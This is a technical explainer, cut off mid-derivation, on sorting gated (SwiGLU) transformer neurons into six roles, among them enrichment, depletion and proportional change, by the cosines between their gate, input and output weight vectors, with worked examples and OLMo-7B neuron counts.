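# Classifying SwiGLU neurons from their gate, up and down projection weights

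## What a gated neuron computes from its three weight vectors

Classifying neurons from their weights is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by analyzing its internal computations. A large language model contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, which are small computing units. Researchers usually study a neuron by running the model on a large amount of text and collecting the passages on which the neuron responds most strongly. They can also study its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. In most current models, every neuron has three weight vectors. Two determine how strongly the neuron responds to an input, and the third determines what it then adds to the model's internal state. By comparing the directions of these vectors, researchers can sort all of a model's neurons into a small set of roles without running the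 model on any text.

### The residual stream and the MLP layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. It then keeps one running vector per token position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. At any depth, this vector equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer reads from the stream by taking dot products between the stream and its own weight vectors, and it writes to the stream by adding a vector to it. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

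The layers come in blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers say feed-forward network, or FFN). Attention moves information from one token position to another. The MLP layer works on each position separately, computing something from the vector there and adding the result back. Its hidden units are the neurons. OLMo-7B, an open model whose weights and training data are both public, has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and 32 MLP layers with 11,008 neurons each, or 352,256 neurons in total. The output of an MLP layer is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so the neurons can be studied one at a time.

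Elhage and colleagues also point out that the coordinates of the residual stream have no meaning of their own. If one rotated the whole space, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave the same. Such a rotation preserves the directions of vectors relative to one another, which is why the analysis of weights compares directions. Saying that a neuron "detects" something is shorthand for saying that the stream has a large component along one of the neuron's weight vectors, as measured by a dot product.

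### From one reading vector to two

In older models such as GPT-2 a neuron has one vector for reading and one for writing. It adds

f(w·x) w_out

to the stream, where x is the stream at that position (after a normalisation step that rescales it), w is the reading vector, w_out is the output vector and f is a fixed activation function. The simplest activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. GELU, the function in GPT-2, is a smooth approximation of ReLU.

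A SwiGLU neuron has two reading vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, write its contribution to the stream as

Swish(w_gate·x) (w_in·x) w_out

A SwiGLU neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with its gate vector w_gate to get the gate value, and with its input vector w_in to get the input value. It applies the Swish activation function to the gate value only, then multiplies the result by the input value. This product is the neuron's activation, a single number. The neuron multiplies its output vector w_out by this activation and adds the result to the stream. GEGLU, the variant in Google's Gemma models, uses GELU instead of Swish and is otherwise identical.

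SwiGLU is a variant of the 2016 gated linear unit, which used a different function on the gate. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tested SwiGLU and several other variants in the MLP layers of a transformer. The third weight matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. After 524,288 training steps on filling in missing spans of text, the held-out log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU and 1.636 with SwiGLU. A layer that multiplied the two dot products with no activation function reached 1.648, so most of the gain seems to come from the multiplication and little from the shape of Swish. These are single runs, though shorter repeated runs differed by only about 0.01 or less. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement.

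SwiGLU has since become the most widely used gated variant, according to *Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up MLP layers that gives Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as examples. The reduction to two thirds of the usual width has also roughly persisted. A plain MLP layer typically has four neurons per dimension of the stream, two thirds of which is about 2.67, and OLMo-7B has 2.69.

### The names in the model files

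Model files store one matrix for each kind of vector, named gate_proj, up_proj and down_proj. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *FeedForward*, a module modelled on Llama 2, the output of gate_proj goes through the activation function, and the result is multiplied by the output of up_proj. So gate_proj holds the gate vectors, up_proj holds the input vectors, and down_proj holds the output vectors. The name "up" is slightly unhelpful, since both gate_proj and up_proj map the stream to the larger number of neurons. TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting the internals of language models, instead calls the three matrices W_gate, W_in and W_out in the documentation of its *gated_mlp module*.

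Sebastian Raschka, who writes explanatory material on language models, notes that the names gate and up are only a convention, and a developer could swap them without changing the operation. The safe way to identify the gate is to look in the model's code for the projection that passes through the activation function. The formula above puts the matrices to the left of x, so a neuron's gate and input vectors are rows of their matrices and its output vector is a column. Shazeer and *Prox* write x on the left, which swaps rows and columns but describes the same neuron.

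Many Llama-style implementations also omit bias terms, the constants that a layer could add to each dot product, so the three vectors completely describe the neuron. "Gate" has an unrelated meaning in mixture-of-experts models, where a router selects which of several MLP layers, the experts, will process a token. Each expert can itself consist of SwiGLU neurons.

### Swish below zero

Swish multiplies a number by its own sigmoid:

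Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

For large positive z the denominator is close to 1, so Swish(z) is close to z; at z = 5 it is 4.97. For large negative z it is close to zero; at z = −5 it is −0.03. Swish therefore resembles a ReLU at both extremes, but unlike a ReLU it is not monotonic. As z decreases from zero, Swish(z) falls to a minimum of about −0.28 near z = −1.28, then rises back towards zero. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) describes this behaviour for the same function under the name SiLU.

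Swish dips slightly below zero for mildly negative inputs. This matters little in a plain Swish neuron, but in a gated neuron it can reverse the sign of the whole contribution, because the output of Swish multiplies a second number that may be large. The gate is effectively off when its value is strongly negative, but not when it is mildly negative. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in OLMo-7B whose most interpretable activations occur at mildly negative gate values.

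### The four sign combinations

Since the gate value and the input value can each be positive or negative, a gated neuron has four cases to distinguish. Take a toy residual stream with three dimensions and a neuron with

w_gate = (1, 0, 0), w_in = (0, 1, 0), w_out = (0, 0, 1).

The first coordinate of x is then the gate value, the second is the input value, and the third receives the neuron's output. For x = (2, 3, 0), Swish(2) is 1.76 and the activation is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28, so the neuron adds 5.28 times its output vector and the stream becomes (2, 3, 5.28). For x = (2, −3, 0), the gate value is the same but the activation is −5.28, so the neuron subtracts 5.28 times its output vector and the stream becomes (2, −3, −5.28). The table adds the two cases with a negative gate value.

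| Input x | Gate value | Input value | Swish(gate value) | Activation | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 0) | 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 | adds w_out |
| (2, −3, 0) | 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 | subtracts w_out |
| (−1, 3, 0) | −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.81 | subtracts w_out, weakly |
| (−1, −3, 0) | −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.81 | adds w_out, weakly |

The activations in the last two rows are weak because Swish never falls below −0.28. When the gate value is negative, the size of the activation is therefore at most 0.28 times the size of the input value. There is no such limit when the gate value is positive. To get an activation of 5.28 in the last row, the input value would have to be about −20 instead of −3.

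A ReLU neuron can only add its output vector, never subtract it. With the reading vector (0, 1, 0), it would add 3 copies on the first input and nothing on the second. A GELU neuron can subtract a little, because GELU has a shallow dip. For both, looking for texts that produce a large positive activation is a reasonable start. For a SwiGLU neuron, this approach leaves out the two sign combinations that give a negative activation and mixes the two that give a positive one, since two positive values and two negative values both have a positive product. GLUScope, a viewer for neuron activations, therefore sorts its text examples by sign combination.

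### Comparing vectors with each other and with the vocabulary

The tool for comparing two weight vectors is their cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, −1 when they point in opposite directions and 0 when they are at right angles. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths or on the choice of coordinates, because rotating the stream preserves angles. A plain neuron has one cosine, between its reading vector and its output vector, while a gated neuron has three, one for each pair of its gate, input and output vectors. In the toy neuron all three are zero. If its output vector were (0, 0.8, 0.6) instead, the cosine between its input and output vectors would be 0.8, and the neuron would write largely along the direction it reads.

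Elhage and colleagues noticed in 2021 that some MLP neurons have a very negative cosine between their input and output weights. They suggested that these neurons may delete information from the residual stream to make room for more, perhaps only under certain conditions. Other researchers later measured the same cosine in GPT-2, and the six-class scheme for gated neurons builds on this work.

Cosines between a neuron's own vectors describe how the directions it reads relate to the direction it writes, but not what those directions represent. The unembedding matrix W_U, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary, can help interpret them. After the last block, the model takes the dot product of the residual stream with each token's vector to get that token's score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Every token thus has a direction in the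 residual stream, and adding a vector along that direction makes the token more likely.

Vocabulary projection multiplies a weight vector by W_U and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. For an output vector, the highest-scoring tokens are those that the neuron promotes when its activation is positive and suppresses when it is negative. For a gate or input vector, they are the tokens whose directions in the stream increase the gate value or the input value. For one neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, the tokens that stand out are "again" and a few closely related ones.

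The projection is most reliable near the end of the model, where few layers come between the neuron and the unembedding. Elsewhere, a vector may project to a list of unrelated tokens and still be important. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly involve a fairly small share of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for information that later layers use but that doesn't correspond to any particular token.

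### What the weights can and cannot supply

All of this needs only the model file, and the cosines can be computed for every neuron, including those that respond to nothing a human reader would recognise. In their 2025 study of twelve models, Gerstner and Schütze needed less than a minute per model to compute them on a single graphics card. The data behind GLUScope, a record of how the neurons of OLMo-7B respond to about 20 million tokens, took roughly five days on one card. A weight also describes the direct effect of one unit on another in every context, which no sample of text can do. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* makes this point in arguing that weights are the natural starting point for a global account of a network. The three vectors alone do not show which inputs the neuron actually receives, and so they do not show which of the four sign combinations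 occur in practice or how often.

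## Preparing the three vectors from a model's weight files

A few lines of code can extract a neuron's three vectors from a model's weight files, but two things can distort the cosines between them. The normalisation layers contain learned gains, which change the directions that a neuron effectively reads. Negating a neuron's up and down vectors together also leaves its output unchanged, so the signs of two of its three cosines are arbitrary.

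### One triple per neuron

PyTorch stores a linear layer's weights with one row per output and one column per input, which is why the gate and input vectors are rows and the output vectors are columns. In OLMo-7B the gate and up matrices measure 11,008 by 4,096 and the down matrix 4,096 by 11,008. The whole extraction looks like this, with * standing for multiplication coordinate by coordinate:

```
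for each layer:
    G = gate_proj.weight     # one row per neuron
    U = up_proj.weight       # one row per neuron
    D = down_proj.weight     # one column per neuron
    g = gain of the norm before the MLP   # all ones if there is none
    h = gain of the norm after the MLP    # all ones if there is none
    for each neuron i:
        w_gate = g * G[i, :]
        w_in   = g * U[i, :]
        w_out  = h * D[:, i]
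        if the norm before the MLP subtracts the mean:
            subtract from w_gate and from w_in their own means
        if dot(w_gate, w_in) < 0:
            w_in, w_out = -w_in, -w_out
        save cos(w_gate, w_in), cos(w_gate, w_out), cos(w_in, w_out)
```

TransformerLens stores the matrices the other way round. Its *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* documentation lists W_gate and W_in with one column per neuron and W_out with one row per neuron. Papers that write x on the left use the same layout. For example, *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) writes the MLP of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 as (σ(xW_gate) ⊙ xW_up)W_down. Mixing up the two layouts may not cause an error. If someone swaps rows and columns in all three matrices, the vectors still have matching lengths, and the code returns 4,096 meaningless cosines per layer of OLMo-7B. The easiest check is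 to count the results, since there should be 11,008.

### The gain in front of the MLP

Most current models normalise the stream with RMSNorm before the MLP reads it. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, the gain g:

x_norm = g ⊙ x / rms(x), where rms(x) = √(mean of the squared coordinates of x)

A neuron takes its dot products with x_norm, but it adds its output to x. To compare reading and writing in the same space, one moves the gain from the stream to the weights:

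w · (g ⊙ x) / rms(x) = (g ⊙ w) · x / rms(x)

For a gate or up weight vector w and the norm's gain vector g, the dot product of w with g ⊙ x equals the dot product of g ⊙ w with x, because both are the sum of the products w_j g_j x_j. Dividing by rms(x) only multiplies the gate value and the input value by the same positive number, so it changes no direction. The neuron therefore effectively reads the stream with g ⊙ w. The output vector needs no adjustment because it does not pass through this norm.

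In a two-dimensional stream with w_in = w_out = (1, 1), the raw cosine is 1, which looks like perfect enrichment. With a gain of (1, 3), the neuron effectively reads with (1, 3), and the cosine drops to 4/√20 ≈ 0.89. The effect is larger between the two reading vectors because the gain multiplies both. If w_gate = (1, 1) and w_in = (1, −1), the raw vectors are orthogonal, but the effective ones are (1, 3) and (1, −3), with a cosine of −0.8.

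The effect of the gains depends on how uneven they are, since a gain that is the same for every coordinate changes only the vector's length. If all gains in g are positive and the largest is K times the smallest, Kantorovich's inequality says that the cosine between a reading vector w and g ⊙ w is at least 2√K/(1 + K). This bound is 0.94 for K = 2, 0.87 for K = 3 and 0.57 for K = 10. With K = 2, the gains can turn a reading vector by up to 19 degrees, which could move a raw cos(w_in, w_out) of 0.5 to anywhere between 0.18 and 0.76. Real vectors will rarely come close to this worst case, but computing K is a quick way to check whether the gains could matter.

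In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) leave the gains and biases out of their formulas for simplicity. They used TransformerLens, which at the time multiplied the gains into the weights by default when loading a model. Their cosines for models such as Llama and Mistral may therefore include the gains even though the formulas do not.

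Two of the twelve models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, have no learned gains or biases in their norms, so their cosines are the same however the gains are treated. If a pattern appears in OLMo as well as in Llama, the treatment of the gains is unlikely to have produced it.

Models differ in how their weight files name and store the gain. In the Llama files on Hugging Face, the gain in front of the MLP is called post_attention_layernorm because the norm comes after the attention layer. In OLMo 2, the same name refers to a norm on the attention layer's output, as the conversion code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/pretrained/weight_conversions/olmo2.py* shows. Gemma's files store the gain minus 1, so one has to add 1 to every entry before using it.

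### Norms after the MLP, mean subtraction and biases

Gemma 2 applies a second norm to the MLP's output before adding it to the stream. The Gemma 2 code in MaxText, Google's open-source library for training language models, applies the two norms in this order. The second norm has its own gain, h, so the neuron's effective output vector is h ⊙ w_out. In the example above, h = (1, 3) would bring the cosine back to 1, and h = (3, 1) would lower it to 0.6. This norm also divides by the root mean square of the whole layer's output, so the other neurons' activity at a token affects how much one neuron adds but not the direction it adds.

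OLMo 2 has only the norm after the MLP, so there the reading vectors need no gain and the output vector does.

| Models | Effective reading vectors | Effective output vector |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B | w minus its mean | w_out |
| Llama, Mistral, Qwen2.5, Yi | g ⊙ w | w_out |
| Gemma 2 | g ⊙ w | h ⊙ w_out |
| OLMo 2 | w | h ⊙ w_out |

The first row contains a mean because the early OLMo models, like GPT-2, use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the stream's coordinates before rescaling. Subtracting x's mean from x has the same effect on the dot product as subtracting w's mean from w, so the neuron's effective weight vector is w minus its mean. If the LayerNorm has a gain, w must be multiplied by the gain before its mean is subtracted. The subtraction removes w's component along the direction in which all coordinates are equal. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions has about 1/4,096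 of its squared length along any one direction, so the change is usually tiny, though it could be larger for a trained vector with an unusually large mean. OLMo is therefore a control for the effect of the gains but not for the effect of subtracting the mean.

Biases do not affect the cosines. A bias on the gate or up projection adds a constant to the gate or input value, which shifts where the value changes sign but not the direction the neuron reads. A bias on the down projection is a constant vector for the whole layer and belongs to no single neuron. LayerNorm's bias b adds another constant, b·w, to each dot product. A large negative gate bias can keep a neuron off on nearly every token, and this would not be visible in the cosines.

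### What TransformerLens changes on loading

For years, the usual way to load a model in TransformerLens was HookedTransformer.from_pretrained, which by default processes the weights in several ways. It multiplies each norm's gains into the layer that follows ("folding", with the option name fold_ln), and it subtracts the mean from the matrices that write to the stream and from the unembedding. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced the end of this default on 17 April 2026. The new loader, TransformerBridge, keeps the raw weights. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, calling enable_compatibility_mode() restores the old processing. Moving a Llama analysis to the new loader without other changes will therefore switch it from effective to raw reading vectors, with no error message.

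The processing changes the weights in place. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* explains that calling the function twice repeats the subtractions, and that only reloading the model undoes the changes. The source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* shows that the old loader skips folding, with a warning, for OLMo 2 and mixture-of-experts models. For weights in reduced precision, the loader logs a recommendation to load without processing, so it is sensible to convert them to 32-bit numbers before multiplying anything in. Folding moves a norm's gain only into the layer after it. The output of Gemma 2's second norm goes straight into the stream, so h has to be applied by hand.

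Subtracting the mean from each output vector does not change what a LayerNorm model computes, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean from each later layer's input anyway. RMSNorm does not, so later layers can use the mean, and this step should stay off because it would change the model's output.

Processing also affects vocabulary projection. Folding multiplies the final norm's gain into the unembedding matrix, and this can change which tokens score highest for an output vector. Subtracting the mean from the unembedding shifts all of a vector's token scores by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

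### The free choice of sign

A neuron with input vector −w_in and output vector −w_out does the same thing as one with w_in and w_out:

Swish(w_gate·x) (−w_in·x) (−w_out) = Swish(w_gate·x) (w_in·x) w_out

Negating both w_up and w_down leaves the neuron's output unchanged for every x, because the two minus signs cancel. (If the up projection has a bias, its sign has to change as well.) Training favours neither version, so which one ends up in the file is a matter of chance. Negating w_gate, however, gives a different neuron, because Swish(2) is 1.76 but Swish(−2) is −0.24.

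The flip reverses both w_in and w_out, so cos(w_in, w_out) stays the same, while cos(w_gate, w_in) and cos(w_gate, w_out) change sign. The sign of either gate cosine alone is therefore arbitrary, and Gerstner and Schütze classify neurons by the absolute value of cos(w_gate, w_out). But the two signs always change together, so whether they agree is a real property of the neuron, and taking absolute values discards it.

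A neuron with w_gate = (1, 0), w_in = (0.6, 0.8) and w_out = (0.8, −0.6) has cosines of 0.6 between gate and input, 0.8 between gate and output, and 0 between input and output. A second neuron with the same w_gate and w_in but w_out = (−0.8, 0.6) has cosines of 0.6, −0.8 and 0, so the two neurons have the same absolute cosines. On x = (2, 0), both have an activation of 1.76 × 1.2 = 2.11. The first neuron changes the residual stream to (3.69, −1.27), nearly doubling the component along w_gate, while the second changes it to (0.31, 1.27), nearly erasing that component.

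One can keep this information by flipping every neuron whose cos(w_gate, w_in) is negative, which is the last step before saving in the pseudocode. The gate and input values then tend to have the same sign, so when the gate is open, the activation is usually positive and the neuron adds its output vector. The sign of cos(w_gate, w_out) then indicates whether the neuron tends to strengthen (positive) or weaken (negative) what its gate detects.

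Without a fixed sign convention, the same neuron can be reported with opposite signs, as happened with neuron 31.9634 of OLMo-7B (layer 31, neuron 9,634, both counted from zero). In the 2025 study its largest positive activation is 5.12 and its largest negative one is −3.48. In the GLUScope paper of 2026, Gerstner and Schütze give 3.48 and −5.12. In the 2025 weights, the gate vector points away from the token "again", the input vector towards it and the output vector away from it. In 2026 the gate vector is unchanged in direction, but the other two are reversed. The example text in which "often" follows "door" has also moved from the negative extreme to the positive one. These differences fit a flip of w_in and w_out. The GLUScope paper takes its weight preprocessing from the pair's follow-up study of what they call weakening neurons, and a sign convention there would explain the change.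 The flip leaves the neuron's output the same, since 5.12 times a vector pointing away from "again" equals −5.12 times its opposite.

| Neuron | cos(w_gate, w_in) | cos(w_gate, w_out) | cos(w_in, w_out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.9634, as published in 2025 | −0.72 | 0.72 | −0.85 |
| 31.9634, after the flip | 0.72 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| 29.4180, as published in 2025 | −0.03 | −0.41 | 0.07 |
| 29.4180, after the flip | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.07 |

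For neuron 31.9634, the geometry would have revealed the missing sign. If the gate vector had a cosine of 0.72 with both other vectors, it would lie within about 44 degrees of each. Those two could then be at most about 88 degrees apart, so their cosine could not be −0.85. The sign adds information mainly when the input and output vectors are close to orthogonal, as in the two-dimensional example.

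The convention is unreliable for the second neuron in the table because its reading vectors are almost exactly orthogonal. The sign of their cosine, −0.03, determines whether the next column is −0.41 or 0.41, and subtracting the mean might be enough to flip it. For neurons like this one, it is better to ignore the sign of cos(w_gate, w_out).

### What the cosines ignore

Multiplying w_in by any nonzero number c and dividing w_out by c leaves the neuron unchanged, and the flip is the case c = −1. Positive values of c don't change the cosines, which is correct because the neuron is the same. But the cosines also stay the same under changes of length that do alter the neuron, such as doubling w_out alone, which doubles the neuron's output.

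Rotating the residual stream doesn't change them either. The earlier point that one can rotate the whole stream without changing the model holds in general only once the gains are part of the weights, because each gain belongs to a particular coordinate and a rotation mixes the coordinates. RMSNorm then only divides by the length of x (up to a constant), which a rotation preserves. This is another reason to prefer effective vectors to raw ones.

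Stretching one coordinate of the stream can change a neuron's cosines. Suppose we double the first entry of every vector that writes to the stream and halve the first entry of every vector that reads from it. All dot products between reading vectors and the stream stay the same, but a neuron with w_in = w_out = (1, 1) now has w_in = (0.5, 1) and w_out = (2, 1), and the cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.8. Without normalisation, the original and stretched models would compute the same function, and there would be no reason to prefer either cosine. With RMSNorm, the two models are not equivalent, because stretching a coordinate changes the length of x and therefore the number RMSNorm divides by. The only linear changes of coordinates that keep the normalisation intact are rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, and none of these changes a cosine.

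## Sorting neurons into six classes by their cosines

Gerstner and Schütze use the three cosines to assign each neuron one of a small set of roles. A plain neuron is the easiest place to start, because it has one reading vector and so only one cosine to interpret.

### One reading vector

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues computed this cosine for GPT-2 models, which use GELU neurons, but did not interpret the values. Gerstner and Schütze interpret them using the example of a stream that represents *review* as the next token. Here, r is the direction of that stream, and a GELU neuron has r as its reading vector. To keep the arithmetic simple, all weight vectors have length 1 and the normalisation leaves the stream unchanged.

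If the stream has a component of 1 along r, the neuron's activation is 0.84. What happens next depends on the cosine between the reading vector and the output vector:

- Near 1, the neuron adds 0.84 along r and the component grows to 1.84. This is enrichment.
- Near −1, the neuron subtracts 0.84 along r and leaves 0.16. This is depletion.
- Near 0, the neuron writes in some other direction, perhaps that of *film*, and the *review* component stays at 1.

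The reading vector could also be −r, which detects that *review* is not the next token. A neuron that reads −r and writes −r is still an enrichment neuron, because the class describes how the output relates to the input, whatever the input means.

Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, call the two extremes "amplifying" and "opposed". They measure how a neuron's activation changes when the residual stream changes slightly, averaged over real inputs, rather than relying on the weights alone. For the GELU models they trained, the weights alone give the right sign, because the slope of GELU, averaged over inputs, is positive for nearly every neuron.

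### Six classes for two reading vectors

A gated neuron can write along its gate vector, its input vector, both or neither. The first two cases differ because only the gate value passes through Swish. If each of the three cosines is roughly 1, 0 or −1, there are nominally 27 combinations.

Gerstner and Schütze are mainly interested in how the output relates to the input, so they sort neurons by the two cosines that involve w_out. The first, cos(w_in, w_out), can be positive, negative or near zero. For the second, cos(w_gate, w_out), they ignore the sign, which is arbitrary, and check only whether the cosine is near zero. This gives six classes. They count a cosine as near zero unless its absolute value exceeds 0.5.

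The last column of the table gives a pure example of each class, using three orthogonal directions: r for "the next token is *review*", v for "the next token is a verb" and f for "the next token is *film*".

| Class | cos(w_in, w_out) | cos(w_gate, w_out) without its sign | Example (w_gate, w_in, w_out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | r, r, r |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | v, r, r |
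| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | r, r, −r |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | v, r, −r |
| Proportional change | between −0.5 and 0.5 | above 0.5 | r, v, r |
| Orthogonal output | between −0.5 and 0.5 | below 0.5 | v, r, f |

Gerstner and Schütze call the neurons in the first five classes input manipulators, since they write along a direction that they also read.

### What each class writes

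Suppose the stream's component along r is either 1 (leaning towards *review*) or −1 (leaning against it), and its component along the verb direction v is also 1 or −1. Swish(1) is 0.73 and Swish(−1) is −0.27, so every activation in this example has an absolute value of 0.73 or 0.27. The table shows what each example neuron adds to the stream.

| Class | review 1, verb 1 | review 1, verb −1 | review −1, verb 1 | review −1, verb −1 |
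|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | +0.73 r | +0.73 r | +0.27 r | +0.27 r |
| Conditional enrichment | +0.73 r | −0.27 r | −0.73 r | +0.27 r |
| Depletion | −0.73 r | −0.73 r | −0.27 r | −0.27 r |
| Conditional depletion | −0.73 r | +0.27 r | +0.73 r | −0.27 r |
| Proportional change | +0.73 r | −0.73 r | −0.27 r | +0.27 r |
| Orthogonal output | +0.73 f | −0.27 f | −0.73 f | +0.27 f |

In the enrichment neuron, the gate value and the input value are the same number s. The activation is s × Swish(s), which is never negative because the two factors always have the same sign. When the stream's *review* component is 1, the neuron raises it to 1.73. When the component is −1, the two factors are negative and multiply to 0.27, so the neuron raises it to −0.73. The neuron therefore pushes towards *review* in both cases, but when s is negative its activation never exceeds 0.48, which it reaches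 near s = −2.2.

The depletion neuron has the same activations but writes −r. It lowers a *review* component of 1 to 0.27, as its name suggests, but it moves a component of −1 to −1.27, making it more negative. It can also overshoot, since a component of 2 gives an activation of 3.52, which takes the component to −1.52. Whether a real neuron removes part of a direction, removes all of it or overshoots depends on the lengths of its weight vectors, which the cosines don't measure.

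In the conditional enrichment neuron, the gate reads "verb" and the input vector reads *review*. For a verb component g, the neuron multiplies the *review* component by 1 + Swish(g). If a verb is likely, the neuron writes *review* back with its existing sign, so 1 becomes 1.73 and −1 becomes −1.73. If a verb is mildly unlikely, Swish is negative and the components shrink to 0.73 and −0.73. The conditional depletion neuron multiplies the *review* component by 1 − Swish(g), so it shrinks the component when a verb is likely and enlarges it slightly when a verb is mildly unlikely. If g is strongly negative, both factors are close to 1 and neither neuron changes the component much.

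The proportional change neuron swaps these roles, so its gate reads *review* and its input vector reads "verb". If the stream leans towards *review*, the neuron changes the *review* component in proportion to the verb component. A verb component of 1 adds 0.73, 2 adds 1.46, and −1 subtracts 0.73. The neuron therefore promotes *review* when a verb fits and suppresses it when one does not. The *review* component mostly determines whether the neuron does anything, because the gate is off once that component is well below zero. If it is mildly negative, the signs reverse and the changes are smaller.

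The conditional enrichment neuron and the proportional change neuron read the same two directions and write to the same one. They do the same thing when the input's component along each direction is 1, but they differ when one component is negative, because only the gate value passes through Swish.

The orthogonal output neuron has the same activations as the conditional enrichment neuron, but it writes them to *film*, leaving the *review* and verb components unchanged. A neuron like this combines two pieces of evidence into a third, and we can't tell from its class alone how the three are related.

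### When the gate is closed

The class names describe what a neuron does when its gate value is positive, which is the minority case. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) studied ten gated models, including Llama, Mistral and OLMo models, and found that 62% to 83% of gate values at a token are zero or negative. They call these gates closed, although a mildly negative one still lets a little signal through.

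A neuron is "strengthening" if the dot product of w_in and w_out, with the norm's gain included, is positive, and "weakening" otherwise. Because this rule has no cutoff, the strengthening group is much broader than the two enrichment classes and makes up 53% to 91% of the neurons in the middle layers. When its gate is closed, a strengthening neuron tends to subtract a small part of what it reads, as the conditional enrichment neuron in the example does when a verb is unlikely.

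Each of these subtractions is small, but there are thousands of them. According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, a gated MLP layer cancels on average 15% to 46% of a direction that an earlier layer added, though a fifth to a third of directions grow instead. When they split this cancellation by neuron, the strengthening neurons with closed gates accounted for most or all of it in every gated model.

One experiment tested whether the negative part of the gate function is responsible by continuing to train Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually scaling that part down to zero. The share of the previous layer's output that the next MLP cancels fell to about zero (−0.002), compared with 0.32 in a control run with the gate function unchanged. The altered model's loss was somewhat worse, at 2.89 instead of 2.72. This is good evidence that the reversal has an effect in the aggregate, but it doesn't show how much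 the reversal matters for any one neuron.

The reversal probably affects enrichment more than depletion. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation between cos(w_in, w_out) and how often a neuron's gate value is positive, so neurons whose output vectors are closer to their input vectors tend to have their gates closed more often. A conditional enrichment neuron may therefore slightly weaken its input direction on most tokens and strongly amplify it on a few. Oh and colleagues give a similar reason for treating gated neurons separately. A gated neuron's response to a change in the stream depends partly on its gate value, so if the gate is usually closed, the average response can have the opposite sign to the one in the weights.

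### Typical and atypical neurons

The six classes use only two of the three cosines. This loses nothing in the pure examples, because if w_out is parallel to both reading vectors, they must be parallel to each other, and if it is parallel to one and orthogonal to the other, they must be orthogonal. Real neurons rarely match the pure examples. A neuron might read *Ireland* and write something closer to *Dublin*, and Gerstner and Schütze chose the word "enrichment" over "increase" because the output is never exactly what the neuron reads. With a cosine of 0.6 between w_in and w_out, a unit output vector has a component of 0.6 along the input vector and 0.8 orthogonal to it.

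Once the cosines take intermediate values, the third one can disagree with the other two. Suppose the reading vectors are orthogonal and the output vector is an equal mix of them:

w_gate = v, w_in = r, w_out = (v + r)/√2

Both reading vectors have a cosine of 0.71 with w_out, so the neuron counts as an enrichment neuron, even though the reading vectors are orthogonal to each other. Gerstner and Schütze add "atypical" before the class name when the cosine between the reading vectors does not fit the class.

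Unlike the enrichment neuron in the table, this neuron can have a negative activation. If the *review* and verb components are both 1, its activation is 0.73 and it adds 0.52 to each of them. If the *review* component is −1 and the verb component is 1, its activation is −0.73 and it subtracts 0.52 from both, which pushes the stream further from *review* and removes about half of its verb component. The activation is negative whenever exactly one of the two components is negative. This never happens with the enrichment neuron, because its reading vectors are identical. Real neurons that count as typical fall between these two cases. Their reading vectors only need a cosine above 0.5 in absolute value, so the gate value and the input value can still differ in sign on some inputs.

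In OLMo-7B, the counts look like this:

| Class | Typical | Atypical |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 24 | 236 |
| Conditional enrichment | 121,673 | 674 |
| Depletion | 243 | 604 |
| Conditional depletion | 12,439 | 44 |
| Proportional change | 23,814 | 128 |
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | none defined |

Atypical neurons make up less than 1% of the conditional classes and proportional change, but 91% of the enrichment neurons and 71% of the depletion neurons. Few neurons in OLMo-7B have all three vectors roughly along one line, with every absolute cosine above 0.5. Of its 352,256 neurons, only 24 enrichment neurons and 243 depletion neurons do. Most enrichment neurons in the model therefore have two different reading vectors.

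In an atypical conditional enrichment neuron, the reading vectors w_gate and w_in are similar, but only w_in is close enough to w_out to pass the cutoff. For example, the cosines could be 0.6 between w_gate and w_in, 0.7 between w_in and w_out, and 0.4 between w_gate and w_out. Such neurons are usually near a boundary between classes, so a slightly different cutoff could change their class.

### Which cosines can occur together

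Not every set of three cosines is possible. Write a for cos(w_gate, w_in), b for cos(w_gate, w_out) and c for cos(w_in, w_out), and scale all three vectors to length 1. Each reading vector then splits into a part along w_out and a part at right angles to it:

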